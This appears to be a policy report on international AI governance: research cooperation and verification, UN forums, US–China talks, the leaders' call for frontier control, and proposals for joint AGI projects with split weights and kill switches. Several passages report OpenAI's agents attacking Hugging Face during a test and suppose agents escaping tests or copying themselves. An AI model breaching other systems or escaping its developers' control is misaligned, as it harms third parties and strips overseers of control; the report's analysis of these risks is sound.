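They then assessed four areas of research for these dangers and found verification mechanisms and protocols less risky than infrastructure and evaluations. Verification mechanisms are tools for checking claims about AI, such as how much compute a training run used. Protocols are agreed procedures and standards. Infrastructure means the computers and software that safety researchers use.

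Verification did well because a good check tests a claim both sides already know about and reveals little else. If a developer says it trained a model on a certain dataset, a tool could confirm or refute that without revealing anything more about the model. Asking what data the developer used would reveal much more. The Open Skies Treaty limits what inspections reveal in a similar way. Members may fly over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors whose resolution they have agreed on.

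Verification tools are also more valuable when rivals develop them together, because neither would rely on a tool the other had built alone. One rival might still hide a flaw in a shared tool to cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. Even with these precautions, inspectors could learn about a data centre's equipment and security while checking something else.

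Protocols scored well because they mostly record what both sides know, and nobody needs access to a model to write them. The main danger is that governments and companies may use them to promote their own interests, as they often do with international standards.

Two examples show how the areas differ on the four dangers. A shared format for incident reports is a protocol, and joint tests of a model's hacking skills are evaluations. The ratings come from applying Bucknall and colleagues' reasoning to these examples.

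| Danger | Format for incident reports | Tests of hacking skills |
|---|---|---|
| More capable AI everywhere | Very low: the format contains no new technique | Low: tests measure ability, though developers may train models to beat them |
| More help for the rival | Very low: both sides know the material | High: methods for getting a model's best performance are useful outside tests too |
| Exposure of secrets | Low, if countries can leave out sensitive details | High: realistic tests may draw on real weaknesses |
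| Chance to do harm | Low: nobody gets access to a model | Medium to high: joint testers may need special access to models and computers |

Sharing test methods can help a rival. For example, testers tell a model to "think step by step" to get its best performance, and some developers now build this instruction into their products. Rivals could avoid much of this danger by cooperating on tests for bias or false statements instead of tests for hacking ability. Bucknall and colleagues do not advise against all cooperation on evaluations.

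The risk of sharing infrastructure also varies. Sharing test software such as the UK institute's Inspect carries little risk, but a shared computing cluster could be used to train dangerous models as well as study them.

Their analysis compares the risks of cooperation but not the benefits, which are the other half of the decision. All 22 authors gave European or North American affiliations. Chinese officials might be more worried about verification than the analysis suggests, since an inspection that counted chips could also show US officials how well their export controls were working.

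The analysis and the survey conflict. Six of O'Brien and colleagues' top ten areas involve better tests for dangerous abilities, which are among the hardest subjects for rivals to share. As with treaties, a low chance of agreement can change the order of priorities. The incident handbook in the invented example could be a better joint project than the tests, although it scored slightly lower. Each country could still develop the tests alone or with allies, so a low place on an international list is no reason to stop funding them.

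Casper and colleagues are more hopeful. Citing Bucknall and colleagues, they include some risk evaluations among the subjects suited to cooperation, and they call better tests for dangerous abilities a shared global interest. Countries might cooperate by sharing general methods, such as how to record a test or how many attempts to allow, while keeping the most sensitive questions and techniques to themselves.

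Some research needs no joint project. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear explosions. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets, and both countries benefited from a lower risk of accidental war. A laboratory that found a simple way to stop AI agents from copying themselves could share it in the same way.

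Researchers cooperate much more than their governments do. Bucknall and colleagues note that American and Chinese scientists collaborate on AI more than scientists from any other two countries. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the main foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

### Assessing evidence and choosing priorities

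The *International AI Safety Report*, one of the main sources for the Singapore draft, has a different purpose, which is to describe what AI can do, what risks it creates and how well the known safeguards work. Independent researchers write the text under Bengio's direction and have the final say over it, while experts nominated by governments and international organisations advise them. Britain's science ministry led the 2024 interim edition, in which 30 countries took part, including the United States and China. Casper and colleagues write that 29 national governments now back the report.

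Giving the writers the final say makes it harder for a government to remove an awkward finding. It also lets a government support the report without accepting every sentence, so the government's support is weaker than a promise to act.

A risk with weak evidence can be a higher research priority than one with strong evidence. Suppose two risks would do equal damage. Ten good studies put the yearly chance of the first at about 5%, while two poor studies put the yearly chance of the second somewhere between 0% and 20%. The first estimate deserves much more confidence, but someone choosing the next study might still pick the second risk, because a better estimate of it could change what governments do, while an eleventh study of the first risk probably would not.

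This is why some subjects with little evidence are high on research agendas. Casper and colleagues note that even basic measures of how far AI has automated AI research still need work, and they make developing them a priority. They also discuss the *International AI Safety Report*'s "evidence dilemma", which is similar to Collingridge's. Acting early may waste effort, while waiting for clear evidence may leave a serious risk unaddressed. Scientists can describe this choice in an assessment, but whoever makes it must judge which mistake would be worse.

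Many of the same people assess the evidence and set the priorities. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, helped lead both Singapore meetings and is one of Bucknall's co-authors. Sören Mindermann, a lead writer of the 2026 Consensus, also worked on all of these. This overlap helps keep the documents consistent, but their agreement counts for less than it would if different people had worked on them separately.

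### Effects on funding and laboratory practice

In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, Singapore's hosts called the 2025 Consensus a "significant international milestone". But funding for the subjects on such a list doesn't show that the list changed funding, because the funder may have chosen them already. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, planned to spend $40 million on 21 areas of AI safety research, including models that only pretend to share their developers' aims. It stopped taking proposals in April 2025, the month of the first Singapore meeting and a month before O'Brien and colleagues published their survey. Neither list can explain its choice of areas, even though both cover similar subjects.

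Influence on other researchers is easier to trace, though the examples here show an effect only on what they write. Both editions of the Consensus cite Bucknall and colleagues on research that competitors could share, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend the 2025 edition to people deciding which research to fund.

Laboratory practice is even harder to interpret, because the people writing the lists also learn from companies. Casper and colleagues used leading developers' practices to write the companion report on agents. A company that follows one of the ten principles may have been doing so before anyone wrote the principle down.

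Casper and colleagues also give a good reason not to expect too much from research agendas. They believe that established methods, such as attack testing and monitoring, could probably have prevented some of the past year's incidents, and that experts had predicted some of them for years. They blame weak market incentives. They consider the science on sexual images of children and other image-based abuse fairly mature, and see adoption as the main obstacle. A law requiring companies to use existing safeguards would probably help more in this area than another research grant.

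The next edition could provide better evidence by recording who paid for work on each of the 2026 priorities, whether they had planned to do so anyway, and which developers used the results.

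## How governments set a common agenda for advanced AI

Some governments would have to change their own policies after agreeing on priorities, a problem that scientists mostly avoid. Governments also meet in several separate forums, and the subjects they prioritize depend on who attends, who writes the text and whether anyone has to act on it.

### The main forums

| Forum | Who takes part | How it decides | Main subjects | What binds anyone |
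|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | The experts write a yearly report | Evidence on AI's effects and risks | Nothing |
| UN Global Dialogue | All governments, with companies and civil society | Two co-chairs summarise the discussion | Opportunities, divides, safety, human rights | Nothing |
| AI summits | Governments and companies that the host invites | Each government chooses whether to sign a declaration | Chosen largely by the host | Political promises |
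| US–China dialogue | Two governments | Both must agree | Risks, benefits and serious incidents | Political promises |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 20 countries and the EU at its launch | Leaders sign a text | Frontier models | Political promises |
| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization | 29 countries that signed its founding agreement | "Extensive consultation" | Development, cooperation and governance | The founding agreement |
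| Manchester Compact (proposed) | Probably the G20 countries | Probably consensus | Human control, disclosure and independent checks | Not yet settled |

Companies and campaigners have seats in many of these forums, but governments set the agenda, negotiate the text and decide whether to carry it out. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the resulting commitments as soft law, meaning promises that a state can break without legal penalty. Only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most important initiatives, so most countries have little influence on the agenda.

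Natorski also studied the language of official texts from the UN, the G7, NATO and other bodies. These texts tend to present AI as an inevitable new era with both opportunities and risks. Diplomats who start from that assumption will discuss how to share and manage AI, but are less likely to discuss whether anyone should build the most powerful systems.

The host country has a strong influence on an AI summit's agenda. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". France called its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit and sought a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which China and India signed but the United States and Britain did not. India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, where the US official Michael Kratsios rejected global governance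 of AI. In just over two years, the summits' focus had moved from catastrophic risk towards development and access, while frontier models had become far more capable.

### How the UN route works

The UN's process began in September 2024, when world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact and promised a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI. The General Assembly created both a year later through resolution 79/325, which limits them to civilian uses of AI. The panel has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates (United Nations, 2026). Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

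The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the Associated Press. The United States could not block the panel because the Assembly decides by majority. But the panel can only inform governments, so losing the vote had very little effect on the United States.

The panel presented its preliminary report in Geneva on 6 July 2026, the first day of the Global Dialogue. According to IISD, a Canadian research institute on sustainable development, the report's main warning was that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing abilities. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, add that the report also covered the power of a few technology companies, the shortage of skills and institutions in the Global South, and mismatched rules across regions. The panel will report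 every year, which is much faster than the IPCC, whose full assessments take several years, but slow for a technology in which Chinese developers can match an American model within four to nine months.

Preparations for the Dialogue lasted six months. The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, collected more than 1,500 written submissions. More than half came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other type of contributor. Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* reports that the co-chairs also invited governments and others to volunteer to lead the discussions on each theme. This process gave small countries and campaign groups more influence over the agenda than they have at most AI meetings.

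Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), puts attendance at more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. By either count, the Dialogue was far larger than any other forum on AI governance, but the United States either stayed away or took only a marginal part.

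The co-chairs wrote a summary of where they thought views were converging, so the delegations did not have to negotiate a joint declaration. This avoids the weeks of bargaining over single words that UN declarations usually need, and one unhappy government cannot hold up the result. It also means no government has agreed to the wording, so nobody can later accuse one of breaking its promise.

### Which subjects rose and fell

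The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four areas of "emerging convergence" from the co-chairs' summary. These do not exactly match the programme's four themes.

| Theme on the programme | Matching area of convergence |
|---|---|
| AI opportunities and implications | AI can help development if countries gain capacity as well as access |
| Bridging AI divides | Countries need investment and help to close gaps in compute, data, skills and institutions |
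| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | None of its own |
| Human rights | Human rights matter throughout an AI system's life, especially the protection of children |
| Not a separate theme | No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to meet |

Safety took up a quarter of the programme, but none of the four areas of convergence is devoted to it. The co-chairs mention risks within the first area, and they want countries' approaches to AI to work together, which could include safety rules. But no area covers testing frontier models, limiting training or reporting serious incidents. Child protection, by contrast, is now the most specific concern on the list.

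States may leave a subject off a list like this because they disagree about it, even if they think it is important. Almost every government can support protecting children, but a sentence on compulsory tests for frontier models would divide them. The list is therefore better evidence of what governments find easy to accept than of what worries them most. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who can speak without the agreement of 163 delegations, named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as his priorities.

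Aneja and Gupta note that warfare and domestic surveillance were largely missing from the Dialogue. The resolution leaves military AI outside the Dialogue's mandate, which explains the absence of warfare. The mandate doesn't rule out surveillance, but many of the participating governments practise it, which may explain why it received little attention.

Timing also mattered, because the Dialogue closed on 7 July, four days before OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face. By September the scientific panel was warning that the incident had exposed the "unravelling" of existing safeguards. The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, will be a better test of whether governments as a group want to give safety a higher priority.

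### Why most states put access and capacity first

The Dialogue's mandate favours these subjects. It calls for governments to discuss AI with the aim of meeting the UN's development goals and closing digital divides, according to CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. The demand predates the mandate. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) records that a senior official of the UN's telecommunications agency, speaking at a smaller meeting in Geneva in July 2025, described a "huge hunger" for inclusive governance that would cover access to skills and infrastructure.

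This order of priorities is sensible for a country that buys all its AI from abroad. Zambia has no frontier laboratories, so it would have nowhere to apply standards it spent a year negotiating for them. With computing time and 50 trained engineers, it could check whether an imported medical model works in its own clinics. A poor country can also see what it lacks today, while a catastrophe caused by a foreign laboratory is uncertain and mostly beyond its control.

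Capacity and safety overlap, though they are treated as separate themes. Kenya has helped with joint safety tests but apparently has not run the models itself, so it has to trust the results from richer partners. Money for compute and training would let more countries judge for themselves whether a model is dangerous.

Governments also agree easily because the wording leaves the difficult questions open. The summary calls for sustained investment but does not say who should pay. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* lists a report on voluntary financing for this purpose among recent UN initiatives. The summary also calls for access to "relevant technologies and resources", which a European diplomat could read as cheaper cloud services and a Chinese diplomat as an end to export controls on chips.

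Aneja and Gupta object to the whole approach. They say the UN assumes that more access to AI is good for poor countries, and so avoids asking who profits from AI and whether it works in development projects. They want the Dialogue to demand disclosure and enforceable red lines from frontier companies. Their point about profit is convincing, because a government that puts its schools on a foreign company's chatbot gains access but also becomes dependent on that company's prices and rules. The co-chairs partly answer this by asking for capacity and "not access alone". Aneja and Gupta acknowledge that the UN lacks the authority to impose enforceable red lines, and the General Assembly seems unlikely to gain it soon.

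### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China, the two governments that could do most about frontier AI, have held their own talks. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to an official dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The dialogue promised to end a two-year freeze, according to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The previous official talks took place in May 2024, and that November Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

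The new talks are part of the US-China trade negotiations. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, led the first round in September, and Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) places it within the eighth round of trade consultations, alongside tariffs and investment. Both men have direct access to their presidents, which is useful. But because AI is now on the same agenda as soybeans and semiconductors, a dispute over either could interrupt the talks. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

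After Xi's visit to Washington that month, the White House announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue," using Trump's preferred term for AI. The next meeting was due by November. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

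The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an Indian opinion article, compares the channel with the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963. Both governments knew what a nuclear incident looked like, but no such shared understanding exists for AI. In the Hugging Face breach, for example, an American company's AI agents attacked another American company. A rule to call when an agent from one country breaks into computers in the other would not have covered it. Had the rule instead been to call when a developer loses control of its agents, China would have learned within days about a kind of failure that its own laboratories might also suffer.

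Even a vague channel has some value. If an agent escaped from an American test and got into the control system of a Chinese power station, the Chinese government might take this for a deliberate attack, and an early call could prevent retaliation. But the American government can pass on only what it knows, and OpenAI took days to connect the attack on Hugging Face with its own test. A channel between governments therefore depends on each country's rules for its developers. Abiri (2026), writing in the Chinese outlet Caixin, suggests that the dialogue should turn next to what developers must do before they release a system.

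### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent described plans to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing testing methods would be the more ambitious plan, since Bucknall and colleagues rated evaluations among the riskier subjects for rivals to cooperate on.

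Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication on AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed on military AI, and said that no major military operation should start without human involvement, The Straits Times reports in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

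This would be broader than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but it is less firm. It does not appear in any written statement from the meeting, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would check compliance. An officer who has 20 seconds to approve a list of targets chosen by an AI system is involved in the decision, but most people would mean much more than that by human control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's advice unless the two sides define which decisions must stay with people.

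UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report published about a week before the next round of the dialogue, said both sides had confirmed it for 27 November. By 5 December, neither government appeared to have published a result or confirmed that the meeting took place. The agreed test methods and working alert channel that Bessent described should therefore still count as plans.

Decisions made outside the talks can also disrupt them. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department announced its limits on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. Bessent says that keeping the American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. That makes a joint slowdown unlikely to come out of these talks soon, but an incident channel still has a purpose, since rivals need such a channel more than friends do. Trump and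 Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### The leaders' call for control of frontier models

On 21 September 2026, days before Xi arrived in Washington, leaders at the UN launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The Tribune counts 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Union. In *Statement*, the Future of Life Institute's response, Aguirre (2026) describes the group as 22 countries led by Finland and Norway, probably counting each signature as a separate country. Other signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

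Their proposals are much more specific than anything in the co-chairs' summary from Geneva. Companies would publish safety protocols and submit to compulsory testing and outside review. Governments would develop common standards and report serious incidents to one another. The UN would consider a new body, similar to the IAEA, that could set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when AI systems pass certain capability thresholds.

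The United States, China, Britain, Japan, South Korea and India did not sign, which helps explain why the signatories could agree on so much. Nearly all the companies that would face the compulsory tests are based in countries that stayed out. Kenya and Norway lose very little by asking for stricter tests of American models, so their support shows that they are worried, but not how much they would give up for safety.

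The signatories have some power over developers as customers. The EU's AI Act already sets conditions for selling in its market. If Canada, Australia and Singapore adopted the same tests, a developer would have more to lose by refusing them and would need to pass only once. The call does not commit these countries to do so. Aguirre's institute wants all countries to go further at once by requiring licences before both development and release, and by closing their markets to companies that fail basic safety requirements.

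The call came about ten weeks after the breach, and its signatories cited Hugging Face directly, which showed how quickly an incident can change an agenda. The same week, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council and asked for common testing standards and better incident disclosure.

### China's new organisation

On 16 July 2026, China and 28 other countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. According to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026), it will be an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. It aims to promote international cooperation and global governance, and to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and equitable direction".

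Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries that week, mainly from the Global South. These appear to be the other signatories. They probably want much the same things they sought in Geneva, since China presents the organisation as a way to spread AI's benefits and narrow the gap with richer countries. China can also supply models that anyone may download, which is a more concrete offer than a paragraph on capacity in a UN text.

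The organisation has a founding agreement between states, so it is legally the most formal of the new forums. But China Daily, a state newspaper, mentions no limits on training, compulsory tests or inspections. A treaty can require its members to pay a subscription and attend meetings without restricting what their companies build, so until the organisation adopts rules, its legal form is a poor guide to how demanding it will be.

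Its relationship with the UN is also unsettled. Guterres attended the signing, and the agreement refers to the purposes of the UN Charter. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a 2025 report from the China-based World Internet Conference, recommends a system centred on the UN. China can support both and raise each subject wherever it expects the better reception. Developed states did the same when they moved intellectual property into the World Trade Organization.

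India has stayed out because of its mutual distrust with China, according to the Tribune, and belongs instead to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology and supply chains. India also did not sign the leaders' call, and has argued that governance must not freeze the gap between countries that have advanced AI and those that want it. The Tribune's writer thinks India should use its position between the two powers to help define an "incident" and a "capability threshold" before Washington and Beijing agree on the definitions themselves. This seems like good advice for other mid-sized countries too, because definitions are easier to influence early and everyone else may have to use them.

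### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

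The G20 is a clever choice of forum. Its members include all six countries that the Tribune names as missing from the leaders' call, as well as Germany, Canada, Australia, the EU and the African Union, which gives poorer countries some representation. The group is small enough to negotiate and includes both leading AI powers. The Netherlands and Taiwan, which are very important to the chip supply, are not members, but a compact on disclosure and independent checks would need them less than a limit on compute would.

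G20 declarations are not legally binding and normally require consensus, so the United States could weaken or block the text. Trump told leaders in Shenzhen that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Burnham's best chance may be to build on promises that Washington has already supported elsewhere. American companies accepted outside audits in the White House accord, and Bessent says Trump and Xi agree on human involvement in military decisions. A compact that combined these promises with a shared definition of a serious incident would be modest, but it would extend to countries that no current text on frontier models covers.

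### Proposals for a UN body on AGI

None of these forums focuses mainly on AGI. Natorski cites a 2023 study by Maas and Villalobos that mapped 47 proposals for new institutions, with functions such as building scientific consensus, enforcing restrictions, responding to emergencies and sharing benefits.

One set of proposals went to the UN itself. In 2025 an expert panel reported to the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, a group of people who used to preside over the Assembly. Its report, *Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, asked for a session of the Assembly devoted to AGI, which would consider four measures:

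- An observatory would follow progress towards AGI and warn governments early.
- An international system of good practice and certification would apply to AGI that developers want others to trust.
- A framework convention would set shared aims, levels of risk and limits that developers must not cross.
- A study would examine whether the UN should have an agency for AGI.

The measures become harder to agree on as they become more powerful. The Assembly could set up an observatory by majority vote, as it did with the scientific panel. Certification would require developers to give testers access to their models. A convention would bind only the states that ratified it, although it could start with general aims and leave the details to later protocols, as the UN climate convention did. The only step proposed for the agency is a feasibility study, probably because the agency's powers would depend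 on the convention. The IAEA was created by a separate treaty, so an Assembly resolution would not be enough to create a similar agency.

Jerome Glenn, who chaired the panel, heads the Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers that had already used the Delphi method to ask experts what rules and institutions the transition to AGI would need. The network's work and the panel's report to the UN therefore support each other less than independent studies would. Yoshua Bengio, another member of the panel, now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, which could do much of the observatory's job without a new institution.

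An AGI agency would first have to decide when its authority begins. OpenAI's president says he believes the company has reached AGI, but many researchers would disagree. If strict duties started at AGI, every developer would have a reason to say that its model fell just short, and its government might support that claim. A better trigger would be a list of abilities that inspectors can test, such as carrying out a long cyberattack alone or doing most of the work of building the next model. Such a list would be close to the thresholds in the leaders' call and would let states act without agreeing on what general intelligence is.

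One strong argument for a separate body is that a meeting about AGI alone would keep the topic from being crowded out. In Geneva, AGI was discussed alongside schools, languages, child protection and rural internet access, and even safety in general did not get its own line in the results. But countries that care mainly about access may see little reason to attend unless the agenda also covers how they would benefit from AGI. The experts tried to win them over by including a fair distribution of benefits among the aims of their draft convention.

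### Wide membership or demanding commitments

Cihon and colleagues expected that international bodies would have to choose between broad membership and demanding rules. The UN Dialogue, which had 163 delegations and produced no commitments, fits this well. The leaders' call contained detailed proposals but involved only about 20 countries.

The US–China talks fit poorly with the pattern of smaller groups making more demanding commitments. They have only two members, but so far they have produced only a channel with no stated threshold and an unwritten military understanding. A small group makes negotiation easier, but that doesn't help much if the members distrust each other and have a great deal to lose. The leaders who signed the call found it easy to be specific partly because others would bear the burden. How demanding commitments are therefore depends as much on how much each member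 would give up as on the number of members.

Who joins can matter more than how strict the rule is. Suppose American developers create 75% of the danger from new frontier models, Chinese developers 20% and everyone else 5%. A demanding rule halves the danger wherever it applies, and a weak rule cuts it by a tenth.

| Agreement | Share of the danger removed |
|---|---|
| Demanding rule, every country except the United States and China | 2.5% |
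| Weak rule, the United States and China only | 9.5% |
| Weak rule, every country | 10% |
| Demanding rule as a condition of sale, met by American developers but not Chinese ones | 40% |

In the last row, the other countries make the demanding rule a condition of entering their markets, and American developers apply it to everything they build because they want those customers. This removes 37.5% of the total danger through American companies and 2.5% through companies elsewhere. The figures are invented, and this case is optimistic. A company could sell a safer version abroad and keep a riskier one at home, and a rule on sales would not cover accidents during internal tests. But OpenAI changed its service to return to Italy, and filed a training summary to sell Astra in Europe.

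This suggests that the countries that signed the leaders' call could take a practical next step without the United States or China signing on. They could agree on one set of tests and one incident report form, and require both from any company that sells them a frontier model. They would have to start with conditions that developers would accept to keep access to the market, which probably means testing and disclosure before any limit on training. If enough large markets joined, an American company might prefer a single G20 standard to several regional ones, and could press its government to accept the Manchester Compact.

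## Proposals for countries to build AGI together

Treaties, summits and market rules are meant to influence AI that companies build. Some researchers want governments to build AGI themselves, through a project that several countries own. The owners could then set its priorities without having to persuade OpenAI or Anthropic to adopt them.

### What "CERN for AI" can mean

The most popular name for such a project is "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, but people use it for projects with very different aims.

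In the mildest version, countries would pool safety research. Chatham House describes growing support for an international research coalition with CERN's scale and collaborative spirit. Ho and colleagues' AI Safety Project has a similar purpose. Companies would keep building frontier models, and the joint laboratory would look for ways to make them safer.

*Building CERN for AI* (2025), by Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes a public laboratory that would build advanced models itself. European countries would found it with trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada, at an estimated cost of €30–35 billion over three years. It would mainly produce general-purpose AI that hospitals and manufacturers could trust, and it would compete with private developers.

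Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, proposes merging the frontier AI work of many companies and countries into one civilian project. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he explains that the partners would first develop secure chips and data centres, then agree on a safety plan, and only then build AI far beyond human intelligence. If they began with the last step, others would probably steal the results. He admits that the idea is not ready for governments to use because it lacks a detailed plan that suits the interests of both companies and states.

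The Future of Life Institute (2024) published a proposal to pair a single facility for frontier training with an inspection agency. Under the proposal, only countries that accepted verifiable rules on compute could import large numbers of chips.

| Main aim | Examples | Effect on private frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Pool safety research | Ho and colleagues' AI Safety Project | They continue as before |
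| Add a public competitor | Petropoulos and colleagues' laboratory | They continue, with a new rival |
| Replace other frontier development | Brundage's merged project, MAGIC, Intelsat for AGI | They stop, join or become contractors |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding a team usually raises the risk of an AI disaster, so a public project that competed with other developers could raise that risk even if its own models were safe. A project that replaced the other developers would end the race only if governments could enforce a ban on all other AGI development.

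### A single legal developer

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose the strictest monopoly, in which MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban outside training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and cloud providers would have to block them. Narrow systems, such as those that detect fraud or read medical scans, would still be allowed. Scher and colleagues later used the same 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in their draft treaty.

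MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, and look for designs that researchers could understand and keep within known limits. It would build something more capable only after proving those models safe. Its first products would probably be scientific results, such as new medicines, which members could share at little cost. The laboratory would be cut off from the internet and might be in Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China.

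Hausenloy and colleagues leave political feasibility aside, so they don't explain why the US government would shut down its own companies' frontier work. They accept that one laboratory may have fewer good ideas than many, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. The demand for proof could also keep MAGIC in its first stage for decades, because nobody knows how to prove that a general-purpose model is safe. People who fear superintelligence would be content with that delay, but countries that had joined for the economic benefits might leave.

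### MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill offers a more detailed plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He bases it on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. He defines AGI more strictly than most, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise.

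The plan has nine founding countries. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are important to the chip supply chain. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, the leading chipmaker, in the hope that China will join later. Taiwan could still invest under the name "Chinese Taipei", perhaps at a discount in return for its factories. Other countries and very large companies could also buy shares.

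Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project. The draft treaty allows a training run above 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project only if the project approves it and can check that the model won't learn to automate much AI research. That threshold is a thousand times MAGIC's. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were well below it, so the ban as written would not have covered them. The project could change the threshold, and would probably have to lower it as soon as it started.

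One or more existing companies would do the research under contract. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as they would otherwise be. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but he thinks it is worthwhile because a project with a long lead could pause at dangerous moments. If the project failed to gain that lead, the world would get AGI earlier without any extra time to make it safe.

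A country outside the project would be "in good standing" if it kept its own training below the threshold and did not attack members. It could buy cheap access to the project's models, trade in AI products and receive a share of the profits. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate the country's sovereignty. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade.

### Split weights and kill switches

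The smaller founders would have good reason to fear an American takeover once AGI existed, since half the project's compute would be on American soil. The atomic bomb project is a precedent. Britain and Canada worked on it with the United States, and in 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full cooperation should continue after the war. But in 1946 Congress cut off both allies, and Britain had to develop its own bomb at great expense.

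MacAskill's first safeguard is to encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that unlocking them would require six of the nine to agree. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, which includes his footnotes, suggests using Shamir's secret sharing. Two points determine a straight line, three a parabola, and six a more complicated curve. Each founder holds one point on that curve, and the secret is the height at which the curve crosses the vertical axis. Any six founders can redraw the curve and find the secret. Five learn nothing about it, because curves through their points could cross the axis at any height.

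But a data centre needs usable weights to run a model, so this method protects stored copies better than a model already running in Texas. The plan therefore adds kill switches that the leaders of every founder could reach. MacAskill doesn't say whether one founder could stop the whole project alone. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a more flexible switch, in which countries regularly send signed messages and the data centres run only while enough messages arrive. If nine founders held keys and the data centres needed four messages, at least six founders would have to stay silent to stop them.

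MacAskill suspects that the United States would reject kill switches. In his milder version, each founding country would own some of the chips and could destroy only those. Allies could then weaken an American takeover but not stop it.

### How the votes would work

| Holder | Share of the project |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
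| Later buyers, including companies | 23% |

Votes are proportional to shares, and the United States has 52% of them, so it could make ordinary decisions alone, which need only a simple majority. A major decision needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The United States could block a major decision, because everyone else together has only 48% of the votes. To pass one, it would need five other founders and another 14.7% of the votes.

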